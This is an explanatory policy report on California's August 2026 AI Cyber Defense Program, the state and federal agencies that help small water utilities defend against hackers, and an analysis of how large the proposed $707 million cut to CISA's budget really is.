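# California's AI Cyber Defense Program and the proposed cut to federal cybersecurity

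## The program and the agencies that defend critical infrastructure

On August 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom directed California's agencies to build an AI Cyber Defense Program, which is to use artificial intelligence to protect state systems, local governments and critical infrastructure from hackers. The California Governor's Office, in *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (2026), contrasted the program with a federal retreat, including President Trump's proposal to cut roughly $707 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal government's civilian cyber defense agency. Gizmodo called the program a "fund" in its headline, *California Building 'AI Cyber Defense Fund' to Protect Critical Infrastructure From Hackers*, but a "program" in the article itself. The governor's office wrote only of a program and announced no money for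 it.

Newsom placed the program in the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), the state's hub for threat intelligence and incident coordination. Cal-CSIC and CISA help the operators of waterworks and power lines but don't run those systems themselves. What the program might add, and what the proposed federal cut might take away, depends on how that help works.

### What there is to defend

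Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would endanger the public, such as water, power, transport, hospitals and emergency communications. The federal definition, which dates from 2001, covers systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health and safety. Federal policy sorts them into 16 sectors. Drinking water clearly falls within the definition, but other cases have been harder to decide. The Congressional Research Service, the research staff of Congress, reports in *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) that by 2006 the Department of Homeland Security had a database of 77,069 critical assets, including petting zoos and water parks.

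A small water utility in a rural California county might have 800 connections, some 2,500 customers, a few wells, two storage tanks and three employees. The State Water Resources Control Board, or State Water Board, estimated in its 2020 plan that about 77 percent of the state's more than 2,800 community water systems serve fewer than 1,000 connections each. Nationally, four in five community systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity of the Municipal Water Sector* (2025). Together, those small systems serve only 7.3 percent of the people who get water from community systems. This difference between small systems' share of utilities and their share of customers has shaped federal law.

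The utility has ordinary office computers for billing and email, and operational technology at its wells and tanks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Operational Technology Security* defines operational technology as programmable systems or devices that interact with the physical environment, or that manage other devices that do. At this utility, it is a controller that reads the water level in a tank, starts a pump when the level falls, and doses the water with chlorine. An intruder on the billing computer can steal customer records or lock them up for ransom, while an intruder on the controller can stop the pumps.

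Utilities once kept the two apart. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Hinchman, 2026), testimony to a House subcommittee for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes how they have come together and been connected to the internet. The connections make sense because pipes and pumps are spread over a wide area, and an operator who can start a pump remotely saves a long drive. But an attacker can use the same connection to reach the pump.

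A vulnerability is a flaw that such an attacker can use. NIST's glossary entry for *vulnerability* includes weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls as well as in the system itself. This broader definition matters for a small utility because it covers an unchanged factory password as well as a programming error in the controller. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the lead federal agency for water system security, reported finding utilities that had kept default passwords, used one login for the whole staff, or left former employees with access.

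A patch is a change to software that repairs a programming error. Installing one takes minutes on an office laptop, but on a pump controller it may require interrupting the water supply. The Congressional Research Service also notes that some utilities run equipment that the manufacturer no longer supports, so a patch may never be released.

Network hardening can help even then. It means changing settings, access rights and network layout so that an attacker has fewer ways in and can do less once inside. The small utility could replace the factory password, give each operator a separate login, close the accounts of people who have left, take the controller off the open internet and put a barrier between the billing network and the pumps. An old controller would still have its flaws, but fewer people could reach them.

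When hardening fails, operators turn to incident response, which means detecting the attack, containing it and recovering from it. For example, if an operator sees a pump running although the tank is full, staff can cut off the intruder by disconnecting the controller from the network, then work the valves by hand. They need to find out how the intruder got in and close that route before restoring the controller from a clean copy, or the intruder may return. Workers took similar first steps in November 2023, after an Iran-affiliated group hacked a Pennsylvania water system. Hinchman said they temporarily halted pumping at one station and ran the system manually. Manual operation requires enough people on hand who know how to do it.

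### Who defends a small utility

The utility's own staff are the first line of defense. They hold the passwords, decide when to install a patch, and are usually the only people who would notice a pump malfunctioning. They also have other work, and a staff of three will keep the chlorine within limits before turning to cybersecurity. Hinchman listed worker shortages, old equipment and limited funding among the sector's difficulties, and added that the legal duty to deliver clean and safe water can crowd out cybersecurity.

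If a city or county owns the utility, its elected board controls the budget and can order the staff to make changes. A large city may also have specialists. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of Cal OES, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, reproduces one city's response plan. Under that plan, the affected department works with a city cyber defense team that judges how serious the incident is, and the city activates its emergency operations center in severe cases. A town with 800 water connections is unlikely to have such a team. Some water systems do not belong to a local government, such as those run by homeowner associations and campgrounds.

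At the state level, Cal OES leads Cal-CSIC. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 979* (2025) most recently amended the section of the Government Code that sets out the center's duties. The center must warn public and private organizations of attacks, coordinate information sharing, assess risks to critical infrastructure, support those who protect it, and maintain a Cyber Incident Response Team. Cal OES offers to scan networks from outside for vulnerabilities, search the dark web for stolen passwords, analyze network traffic, and examine disks and memory after an attack. It also offers a free 30-day license for software that monitors individual computers for intruders. The license is useful in an emergency, but it is unclear what happens after it expires.

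Cal-CSIC can offer this help, but the section gives it no power to make a water utility install a patch, change a password or admit the response team. The California Department of Technology (CDT) sets binding security policy only for state agencies, which do not include local water districts.

The State Water Board is the state body that can give the utility orders. It enforces California's drinking water act, and nobody may operate a public water system without its permit, according to the digest of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1188* (2024). Maven's Notebook's *Protecting public health* (2026) describes the board's Division of Drinking Water, which oversees permits, water quality monitoring and compliance for thousands of systems, from rural providers to big urban utilities. The board's job, however, is to make sure that the water is safe and the supply dependable.

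In March 2023, EPA tried to use this kind of authority for cybersecurity. It told states to examine the security of operational technology during the on-site inspections of water systems they already conduct every three years. Opponents sued, arguing that EPA had skipped the procedure for making such a rule and exceeded what the Safe Drinking Water Act allows. EPA withdrew the requirement that October.

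The remaining federal rule requires community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their computers, prepare an emergency response plan, certify to EPA that they have done so, and review the work every five years. It covers about 9,600 systems. These are roughly 19 percent of community systems but serve almost 93 percent of the customers, so the threshold is reasonable for a regulator with limited staff. According to the Congressional Research Service, EPA stated that more than 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements of the rule. Inspected systems may not be typical, but the figure does not suggest that a legal duty solves the problem.

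The example utility has 2,500 customers, which puts it below the threshold, so the assessment is voluntary. When GAO recommended that EPA review its legal powers, EPA identified the lack of a requirement for small drinking water systems and for wastewater systems as a critical weakness, and reported that existing water law limits its ability to address the problem.

CISA can issue binding operational directives only to federal agencies, according to its *Resources for Lawyers*. It has offered water utilities security assessments, training, warnings and advice from specialists in its regional offices, but utilities may decline any of these. A 2022 law directs CISA to require certain operators to report cyber incidents. The rule CISA proposed in April 2024 would again exclude small utilities, covering only water systems that serve more than 3,300 people. National reporting requirements were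 still being developed in May 2026, and Hinchman told the subcommittee that the full scope of incidents in the sector was unknown.

Many organizations also rely on shared services. The largest for local governments is the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which a nonprofit runs. Its members receive threat reports, notices of vulnerabilities in their systems, alerts when their passwords turn up in a breach, and a tool that blocks connections to known malicious sites. Analysts staff its operations center around the clock. MS-ISAC serves only public bodies. Trade associations founded a counterpart for the water industry, WaterISAC, in 2002, which passes threat information to its members.

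Cal OES now sponsors free MS-ISAC membership for California's public entities, with conditions. A member must name a contact, register for the state's cybersecurity task force, assess its own security within 30 days and again each year, and work through the state's security roadmap in phases. A utility can avoid these conditions by not joining, but the center cannot give utilities orders, and attaching conditions to a free service is one of the few ways it can influence them.

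The small utility can therefore get help from many sources, but hardly anyone outside its governing board can make it secure its pumps. Improvements depend largely on someone offering help and the utility finding time to accept it, so a cut to an agency that mostly gives advice can matter. Hinchman warned that the proposed reductions at CISA might limit federal support for vulnerability assessments and resilience planning at water systems. He did not estimate how many utilities would lose that support, and more help alone would not fix the shortage of staff to act on it.

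In March 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling on state and local governments to take more responsibility for the resilience of infrastructure. That same month, the Department of Homeland Security ended some of the arrangements through which federal agencies and private operators had coordinated. A year later, the Congressional Research Service found that the detailed policies to carry out the order were still not available. Newsom and Trump agree that California should do more for its own utilities, but they disagree about how much the federal government should continue to do.

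### How a budget request becomes law

The $707 million cut is part of the president's budget request for fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. The House and Senate appropriations committees write the 12 annual spending bills, including the one that funds the Department of Homeland Security and with it CISA, and they may adopt, change or ignore the president's figure. The House committee reported its version of that bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 9310* (2026), on June 12. The cut becomes law only if both chambers pass the same bill with the cut in it and the president signs it.

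Congress often misses the deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Lapses in DHS Appropriations* (2026) explains that if a bill is not law when the fiscal year ends on September 30, either Congress passes a continuing resolution, commonly called a stopgap, or funding lapses and the affected agencies partly shut down. A stopgap generally continues spending at the rate set by earlier appropriations, apart from any exceptions Congress writes into it. Under a stopgap, CISA therefore keeps its old level of funding for the time being, whatever the president has requested, and the cut is postponed without Congress having accepted or rejected it.

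That was the position in early December 2026. On September 1, Congress had passed a stopgap that runs through December 11 (CBS News, *Congress passes funding bill to avoid October shutdown, pushing fight past midterms*, 2026). *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quoted a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee who expected another stopgap, lasting until February or March. The previous year had gone worse. The House committee reported a Homeland Security bill for fiscal 2026 in June 2025, but the Senate committee never formally took one up. The department went through more than one lapse in funding before its full-year budget became law on April 30, 2026, seven months into the fiscal year.

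## California's cyber defenses before August 2026

California created Cal-CSIC in 2015, according to StateScoop, about eleven years before Newsom put it in charge of the AI Cyber Defense Program. The Legislature wrote the center into law in 2018 with Assembly Bill 2813. Under that law, its primary mission is to reduce the likelihood and severity of cyber incidents that could damage the state's economy, its critical infrastructure, or public and private computer networks.

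Cal OES, CDT, the California Military Department and the California Highway Patrol share the work and the budget. The Highway Patrol is included because the center needs police officers to collect evidence for criminal cases. The law also gives seats to the Attorney General, the public universities and several federal agencies, including the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security.

### Staff and money

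Cal OES started the center with redirected federal homeland security grants and state funds worth about eight positions. The grants were shrinking, so in 2020 the partners asked the Legislature for 24 permanent positions, but they got them for only three years. In 2022, as the money was running out, they prepared Cal OES's *Budget Change Proposal* to ask for lasting funding and to grow from 24 positions and $11.5 million a year to 40 positions and $28.7 million.

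Their main argument was workload. The center counted 460 incidents in 2021, up from 126 in 2020, though some of the increase may reflect better counting, since the center introduced a new system for collecting incident reports in 2021. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, was involved in 198 of the 2021 incidents. Eleven incidents needed a team of two or three people for up to three days, and for six of those the center had to borrow more people from the Military Department.

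Cal OES also calculated that the center had 0.95 staff per million residents, while Wisconsin had 19 and New York City's cyber command had 28. A city command does a different job from a state hub, and Virginia and Washington had fewer staff per resident than California. Still, the center's few dozen people were a small team for a state of nearly 40 million.

The Legislature gave Cal OES and CDT what they had asked for, which together made up most of the request. Industry Insider's *Millions for Cybersecurity, Next-Gen 911 in State Emergency Office Budget* listed $23.2 million and 14 new positions for Cal OES's share of the center in the 2023–24 budget. Industry Insider separately listed $3.4 million and three positions for CDT.

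Lawmakers wanted an account of the results in return. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* (2025) covers July 2023 to June 2024. Cal OES had filled 24 of its 26 positions, after pausing recruitment in the summer of 2024 while the state decided on budget cuts. The report does not give the center's total spending, so the budget figures are a better guide to its size.

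### The gaps in Cal-CSIC's coverage

The partners had listed ten gaps between the center's legal duties and what it could do. The 2025 report describes progress on all ten, but several remained large.

The center lacked a full record of which systems in the state were connected to the internet, who ran them and where they were vulnerable. Without one, it depended on victims to report attacks voluntarily, and it often learned of an attack too late to prevent it. It had bought software that scans from outside for exposed equipment, but it needed each organization's consent to keep its records current. A planned scorecard to rate cyber risk across the state was not ready.

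Cal OES had drawn up a list of 1,309 critical infrastructure assets with federal help. The list included 174 energy assets and 196 water and wastewater systems, so it left out most of the state's community water systems. Limiting the list this way is a sensible way to set priorities, but a utility with 800 connections is unlikely to be on it.

Coverage was also uneven between sectors. The center met with public energy utilities every month, while Cal OES said it still had to develop relationships with the water and agriculture sectors. A 2022 law, SB 892, had already required Cal OES and the center to plan outreach to those two sectors, and Industry Insider reported that the 2023–24 budget included $531,000 for the work. By mid-2024 the center had a plan for both sectors, which was still less than the regular contact it had with energy utilities.

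The center's operational technology laboratory was also biased towards energy. The utility Pacific Gas and Electric had helped it build a replica of a substation's computer system, on which staff could rehearse an attack and its defense without causing a blackout. The equipment was old, so staff had to simulate some of the servers in software. The laboratory had no water or communications equipment, so staff could not test whether a patch would stop a chlorine pump.

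The center had planned to automate routine work such as sorting alerts and starting a response, but Cal OES wrote that it first had to define the procedures it wanted to automate. AI software does not remove that need, because a faster alert will not by itself speed up the response if staff have not decided who may disconnect a system and when.

The other gap was in analysis. The center's intelligence staff issued 111 advisories during the year, often working beyond normal hours. Cal OES estimated that the analysis of generative AI threats already required of the center would by itself mean tripling output.

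This account ends in June 2024, and the center may have closed some of these gaps in the two years before Newsom's announcement. But the state's 2026 plans again call for a better training range and stronger protection for operational technology, which suggests that some gaps remained.

### Cal-Secure and the state's own agencies

Cal-CSIC advises organizations across California, but the state must also defend its own computers. In October 2021 it released *Cal-Secure* (2021), a five-year cybersecurity plan for the executive branch from the California Department of Technology (CDT). The California Governor's Office's *Newsom Administration Announces First Multi-year Cybersecurity Roadmap* cited $260 million in recent investments at CDT and other state bodies, plus $11.3 million in one-time funding and $38.8 million in annual funding in the state budget.

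The plan set out 29 technical capabilities and gave agencies a target year for each. It also had 15 optional initiatives in areas such as training and recruitment. The state's chief information security officer wanted every agency to complete at least 80 percent of the capabilities. Cal OES's *Summary of Progress on the Cal-Secure Multi-Year Horizon Roadmap* (2025) records agencies' progress by mid-2024.

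| Priority | Target year | Examples of capabilities | Average completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2021–22 | Multi-factor authentication, vulnerability management | 89% |
| 2 | 2022–23 | Patch management, incident response, constant monitoring | 81% |
| 3 | 2023–24 | Log management, operational technology security | 73% |
| 4 | 2024–25 | Disaster recovery, software supply chain management | 62% |
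| 5 | 2025–26 | Encryption, insider threat detection | 64% |

The first two groups passed the 80 percent mark, the third missed it, and the last two were not yet due. The averages include some weak areas. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, stood at 94 percent, but operational technology security stood at 56 percent. That is a poor figure for a government that runs 138 drinking water systems at prisons, state parks, highway facilities and elsewhere. The state is the water utility at these sites, so a lack of authority does not explain the weakness.

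An agency can also have a security capability that protects little. It might, for example, introduce multi-factor authentication for its office staff but not for the contractors who maintain its servers. To check for this, the Military Department tests agencies every two years with two teams, one that reviews the defenses and one that simulates an attack. The average score rose from 55 out of 100 in 2021–22 to 69 in 2023–24. The criteria change over time, so the years are not strictly comparable, but the scores suggest real improvement from a low start.

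Four in five agencies blamed staff shortages, and 68 percent blamed their budgets. Each agency had to pay for its own test, at an average of $104,000, which is hard on a small board or commission. The 2023–24 budget added $73.6 million and 111 positions for security across state government, but the state then froze some spending and cut operating expenses by 7.95 percent because it expected large deficits.

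CDT responded by sharing its specialists with other agencies. About half of the state bodies it surveyed used its monitoring service, in which CDT staff watch an agency's network for signs of attack. It also lent security chiefs to small agencies, and by its count they closed more than 400 critical gaps. Cal OES argued that statewide services like these bring a better return than funding each agency separately.

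The Legislative Analyst's Office (2023), which advises lawmakers on the budget, offers some independent support for that view. It looked at state bodies that do not report to CDT and suggested that the Legislature consider more shared contracts. In Industry Insider's summary of the complaints behind this suggestion, many of these bodies found CDT's guidance hard to understand and the tools it recommended too expensive, and some did not know whether they were supposed to report to CDT.

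Public records do not show whether individual agencies, such as the Department of Water Resources, met their duties under Cal-Secure. The Legislature had asked for each agency's progress, but Cal-CSIC and CDT left it out because it might expose vulnerabilities. This was a good reason, since a ranking of the weakest agencies would help an attacker.

### Orders and laws on AI

Cal-Secure's 29 capabilities did not include a separate defense against AI. Newsom first addressed the threat from AI to infrastructure in *Executive Order N-12-23*, which he signed on September 6, 2023. Most of the order concerned the government's own use of generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. But one paragraph required Cal-CSIC and the State Threat Assessment Center, another part of Cal OES, to analyze by March 2024 how someone could use generative AI against California's energy infrastructure.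 They also had to draw up a strategy for assessing other sectors, give the governor a classified briefing and, where appropriate, publish recommendations.

The state met the order's first deadline, for a general report on the benefits and risks of generative AI. In that report, the California Government Operations Agency (2023) listed the energy analysis as future work. Newsom (2024) gave the next public account on September 29, 2024, six months after the analysis was due. He wrote that Cal OES had been working with developers of frontier models to analyze the risks to energy and had brought power companies together to share information about threats and security strategies, but he did not say that the analysis was finished. A classified briefing may have taken place without an announcement.

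Newsom made that statement as he signed SB 896, which turned part of his order into law and extended it beyond energy. Under Public.Law's *Government Code section 11549.65*, Cal OES must analyze the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties, and give the analysis to the governor. The California Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024) also requires a yearly high-level summary for lawmakers. But Cal OES has to perform the analysis only "as appropriate", which gives it wide discretion over timing and scope.

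On signing the bill, Newsom told Cal OES to assess water infrastructure next and communications soon after. This instruction was the most relevant to small utilities, but it is unclear what came of it. The California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) lists guidelines, training and pilot projects as work done under the 2023 order, but no infrastructure analysis. When the Governor's Office described its earlier steps in August 2026, it did not mention a water or communications assessment either. Cal OES may still have done the work, some of which would be confidential, but a water operator would have found little information about its conclusions.

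AB 979, enacted on October 3, 2025, requires Cal-CSIC to write a California AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a set of procedures for reporting threats and vulnerabilities that involve AI. Companies that sell AI services to the state will have to report what they know about flaws in those services. The playbook may offer other organizations a voluntary way to report. The center must keep the shared information confidential, and only approved state employees and contractors may receive it.

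The Legislature modeled this on a January 2025 playbook from CISA, the federal agency that Trump would later propose to cut, and told Cal-CSIC to take account of federal practice.

The playbook's deadline changed as the bill moved through the Legislature. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 979 (Irwin)* (2025), which examined an April version, gives July 1, 2026. AGORA's *California AB 979* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in an online archive of AI laws, gives January 1, 2027, so the playbook was not yet due in August 2026. Cal OES told the committee that the work would cost about $713,000 in the first year and $463,000 a year after that until the playbook was complete. The estimate included two temporary staff with AI expertise, which suggests that the center did not already have enough people with those skills.

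SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also became law in 2025. It requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report certain critical safety incidents to Cal OES. They must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set and tell the agency about in writing.

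Cal OES has opened a confidential portal for these reports on Cal-CSIC's website, and the public can use it too. The page has no count of the reports received. SB 53 is valuable to Cal-CSIC because a developer's report of a serious incident with a new model might alert the center to a danger before it reaches a utility. However, the act's reporting duties fall on developers, and it does not require a water district that suffers an AI-assisted attack to tell anyone.

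Newsom's order N-5-26 of March 30, 2026, is about procurement and has less to do with cyber defense than the later announcement might suggest. It gave CDT and the Department of General Services 120 days, until July 28, to recommend new certifications in which companies seeking state contracts would explain how they prevent misuse of their technology, such as illegal images, harmful bias and civil rights violations. Other agencies had the same deadline to widen employees' access to approved AI tools, expand training and publish advice on collecting less personal data. When Newsom's office cited the order on August 10, it did not say whether the agencies had done any of this.

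If the federal government labels a company a supply chain risk, California's chief information security officer must review the decision. If he finds it improper, the California Department of Technology and the Department of General Services will issue guidance so that state agencies can keep buying from that company. This could matter for cyber defense because a small number of developers make many of the AI tools used for it.

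### Cal-Secure 2.0

The state replaced its five-year plan on July 31, 2026, ten days before Newsom announced the AI Cyber Defense Program. The California Department of Technology's *Cal-Secure 2.0* (2026) presents AI as the main reason for the change. According to the department, the time attackers took to exploit a newly discovered flaw had fallen from months to hours, so an agency that installs patches once a month would be far too slow.

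The new plan has ten priorities and 15 initiatives, and several closely resemble parts of the later August announcement. CDT wants to use AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, to search for vulnerabilities in the state's code and in software it buys. Other tools would sort the findings by severity, test patches and, in the most mature cases, make the repairs. CDT also proposed a faster route for buying AI-based defenses, arguing that the existing approval process predated the threat. The plan calls for human oversight and clear limits on what the tools may do by themselves.

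It also covers infrastructure. Agencies should protect the operational technology behind transport, water, energy and public safety, and practice restoring it after a realistic ransomware attack. CDT and Cal-CSIC would rebuild the state's training range as a place to test new tools before agencies rely on them. Smaller agencies would get shared help with patches and monitoring.

CDT describes the plan as guidance for agencies' own strategies, not "a compliance document or one-time checklist". *California launches next phase of state cybersecurity plan* (California Governor's Office, 2026) likewise promotes the freedom the plan gives agencies to concentrate on their largest risks. Agencies must still follow existing state security policy and undergo regular audits and tests. But the new plan does not give each initiative a date or a budget, and on August 9 it was too new for any agency to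 have met it or failed to.

There is a good case for the flexible approach. A licensing board with 17 employees does not need the same defenses as the Department of Water Resources, and a uniform checklist can push it to buy tools it will hardly use. But flexibility also makes progress harder to measure. Under the old plan, the test was whether an agency had a capability by its target year. CDT intends to replace that test with common measures of maturity and automated reporting, and outsiders will be able to follow progress only if it publishes enough of the results.

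In its review of the old plan, Cal-Secure, the California Department of Technology wrote that agencies had completed over 80 percent of "all 4" priorities, although the plan had five, and the target year for the fifth had ended a month earlier. It also said California had invested over $1 billion in cybersecurity "from 2019-2020", before Cal-Secure existed. It did not break the figure down or reconcile it with the much smaller sums that the governor's office announced in 2021.

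### What was missing on August 9, 2026

By August 2026, California had a hub for warnings and incident response, a security plan for its agencies, and several legal duties to study AI threats. It had also decided in principle to use AI for defense, but no office had the specific job of using AI to defend others, such as counties, cities and water districts. Cal-Secure 2.0 was written mainly for the executive branch. It mentioned helping every level of government but did not make any one office responsible for bringing AI-based tools to local agencies.

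Agencies also did not each have an official responsible for AI security. They already had information security officers, and the 2023 order had told each agency to appoint a senior manager to keep an inventory of its own high-risk uses of generative AI. But defending the agency against attacks that used AI was left to security staff, who said they were already short of time and people.

Most of the policy steps since 2021 had changed little for the water utility with 800 connections. A Cal-CSIC scan might well have found a flaw in its pump controller, but the three employees would still have had to decide for themselves whether to install the patch.

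## The proposed $707 million cut to CISA

CISA is one of the few sources outside California of free expert help for that utility. The agency had been shrinking for more than a year before Trump proposed cutting its budget by $707 million, and at first its staff shrank faster than its budget.

### Staff losses and the 2026 budget

CISA's staff fell by about a third, from 3,395 at the end of September 2024 to 2,285 at the end of March 2026, according to personnel data in the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025) reported that hundreds had already left by May 2025. The Department of Homeland Security had offered its staff deferred resignations and early retirement that April. The steepest drop came later, between September 2025 and March 2026, when CISA lost almost 900 people.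 Some of them may have agreed to leave months earlier and stayed on the payroll until their departure date.

Congress had not asked for these losses. It gave CISA $2.873 billion for fiscal 2025, and the agency's budget for that year provided for 3,732 positions. In October 2025, during a government shutdown, the administration also laid off nearly everyone in CISA's Stakeholder Engagement Division, which works with infrastructure operators, foreign governments and universities. A federal judge ruled the layoffs invalid in December, and CISA rehired the staff, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

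By then Trump had also asked Congress to shrink the agency. His request for fiscal 2026 was $2.378 billion, $495 million or 17 percent less than in 2025, with about 1,000 fewer positions. The Cybersecurity Division would have gone from 1,267 positions to 1,063. In June 2025, a House appropriations subcommittee approved a smaller cut of $134 million, after members of both parties expressed concern about losing important cyber capabilities, according to MeriTalk. Its Republican chairman, Mark Amodei, still accepted much of the administration's criticism. He cited claims that CISA had strayed from the authority Congress gave it, and said the bill would return it to protecting federal networks. Lauren Underwood, a Democrat on the panel, said even the smaller cut would benefit only cybercriminals.

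Negotiators agreed in January 2026 on $2.6 billion for CISA, CyberScoop reported, but a dispute over immigration enforcement shut the department down from February 14 until the final law passed on April 30. The law gave CISA $2.605 billion, $268 million less than in 2025. This cut was twice as large as the one the House panel had approved and a little over half of what Trump had wanted.

Lawmakers also tried to stop the loss of staff. According to *Homeland Security*, a bill summary from the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, they set aside $20 million for hiring in critical positions and restored money for a center that shares threat information with election offices. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026) reported that a statement accompanying the January agreement told CISA to keep its workforce in line with the positions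 lawmakers were funding. The instruction was sensible because CISA had lost staff in 2025 despite a full budget.

### What the 2027 request would cut

Trump sent Congress his budget request for fiscal 2027 on April 3, 2026, 27 days before the 2026 law passed. He asked for $2.487 billion and 2,865 positions for CISA, 867 fewer positions than in the 2025 budget.

This was still 580 more positions than CISA had employees in March, so the agency would grow from its reduced size if Congress approved the request and the administration filled the jobs. Of the positions that would disappear, 301 were already vacant, and CISA said it had checked that none of them was critical to its mission. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that his department planned to rebuild parts of the agency, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone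 Capabilities*. But the request would take $18 million from the fund that CISA uses to pay cyber specialists more, which might make rebuilding harder.

The Stakeholder Engagement Division would close. CISA would keep only the division's team that supports eight of the 16 infrastructure sectors, moving it to another part of the agency with $6.6 million more. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) described the division's offices as a primary link between CISA and the state, local and private organizations that run much of the country's infrastructure.

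A water utility would probably notice the cuts to testing and field advice more. The team that assesses vulnerabilities for infrastructure operators would lose $19.3 million. CISA estimated that this would reduce its penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a network to find its weak points, by about 60 percent, or perhaps 240 tests. That implies a drop from about 400 tests nationwide to 160. CISA's regional offices would lose $42 million and 71 of the field advisers who help local governments and utilities secure their networks, Cybersecurity Dive reported from the agency's detailed budget request.

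CISA would also stop spending $45 million on cybersecurity training for its partners and refer them to other free resources. CyberSentry, a program that places sensors on the networks of participating infrastructure operators to detect intruders, would lose three quarters of its funding. CISA said better technology had made the program cheaper. That may be true, but 75 percent is a very large saving to expect from a program that CISA called "a key capability".

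Other cuts affect research and analysis. The National Infrastructure Simulation and Analysis Center, which develops software to study risks that spread from one sector to another, would lose $18.5 million, most of its budget. A system that combines threat data from across CISA would lose 55 percent. The agency would also stop developing shared security services for critical infrastructure.

Several of the programs that would close have little to do with hacking. CISA would end its chemical security program, which has 223 positions, because the law that authorized the inspections has lapsed. It would also end its work on bombing prevention and school safety, which the administration regards as a job for the states, eliminating 63 positions. The 14-person election security program would close too.

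Some parts of the agency would grow. CISA would spend $66 million more on equipment and software for the program that monitors federal networks, and add 137 positions it describes as critical. It would also hire 53 more cybersecurity state coordinators, its liaisons in the states. Fifty would be junior staff assisting the existing coordinators, so California would presumably get one. The new coordinators would make up for some of the lost field advisers, but one junior coordinator cannot visit many of California's small water utilities.

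### How large the cut is

Reporters noticed on the day of the budget request that its figures for the cut did not match. The budget summary listed a cut of $707 million, while another budget document implied $361 million. CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* (2026) suggested that the two might measure the cut against different years. The department did not immediately respond to CyberScoop's questions about the difference.

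Congress had not yet passed the 2026 law, so the Office of Management and Budget's *Budget of the U.S. Government* (2026) compared the department's 2027 figures with a full year of spending at the rate of the last stopgap. For CISA, that rate equaled its 2025 budget of $2.873 billion, so the choice of year does not explain the difference.

The $361 million figure covers only one of CISA's three accounts. The Department of Homeland Security's budget overview shows the operations and support account, which pays for salaries and daily work, falling from $2.383 billion to $2.022 billion. The procurement account falls by $69 million, and the research account rises by $44 million. Together, these changes reduce CISA's total budget by $386 million.

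That total hides a deeper cut to CISA's existing work. The request would move most of the department's work on weapons of mass destruction into CISA, along with $325 million to pay for it. That money would fund tasks such as detecting biological and radiological threats, and would not help a utility secure its pumps. Without the $325 million, CISA would have $2.162 billion, or $711 million less than in 2025.

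The $707 million figure is probably the cut to CISA's existing programs before this transfer. The department's four listed decreases add up to $706 million, and the White House budget lists the move of the weapons office separately. This is an inference because the Office of Management and Budget did not show its calculation, and it leaves a few million dollars unexplained.

News reports also differed on the percentage. Cybersecurity Dive wrote that $707 million was roughly 30 percent of a 2025 budget of $2.4 billion, but that budget covered only the operations account. The cut is about 25 percent of the whole agency's $2.873 billion budget.

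The baseline changed again on April 30, when Congress set CISA's 2026 budget at $2.605 billion and moved the weapons work to other parts of the department. The table compares the request with both years' funding, using figures from the Congressional Research Service and the Department of Homeland Security.

| Comparison | Earlier budget | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations account, from 2025 | $2.383 billion | $2.022 billion | –$360 million (15%) |
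| Whole agency, from 2025 | $2.873 billion | $2.487 billion | –$386 million (13%) |
| Whole agency without the weapons work, from 2025 | $2.873 billion | $2.162 billion | –$711 million (25%) |
| Whole agency, from the 2026 law | $2.605 billion | $2.487 billion | –$118 million (5%) |
| Whole agency without the weapons work, from the 2026 law | $2.605 billion | $2.162 billion | –$443 million (17%) |

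The last row best shows what CISA's existing programs could still lose. The $707 million cut that Newsom cited in August 2026 matched the April request, but by then Congress had lowered CISA's budget by $268 million from the level the request was based on.

Government Executive called the 2027 proposal a sharp escalation because the $707 million cut is over $200 million larger than the one Trump sought for 2026. But his total request for CISA was $109 million higher than his 2026 request, though it now included the weapons work.

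### The arguments for and against the cut

The administration gave its reasons in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of Homeland Security*, a chapter of the budget. It wanted CISA to return to its core mission, which it defined as defending federal networks and making critical infrastructure more secure. It also wanted to close offices that duplicated state or federal programs. It accused CISA of poor management, self-promotion, and being "more focused on censorship" than on protecting critical systems.

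The censorship charge goes back to 2020, when CISA worked with technology companies to counter online misinformation about the election. The administration says CISA's engagement offices became a hub for suppressing lawful speech and targeting the president. CISA denied under President Biden that it had ever run a censorship program and said it had ended its work on misinformation during his term.

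Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, replied that the disputed work had cost $2 million in 2023 and had begun during Trump's first term at the urging of Republicans in Congress. The budget chapter gives no figure for this work. If Thompson is right, its cost was equal to about 0.3 percent of the proposed cut. The entire election security program, which included advisers and information sharing for election offices, accounts for only $40 million of the cut, or less than 6 percent.

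The disputed work cost too little for ending it to explain a cut of this size, though even a small program can violate free speech. CyberScoop also found that the administration had reused the wording of its 2026 proposal and was proposing to end programs that CISA had already closed.

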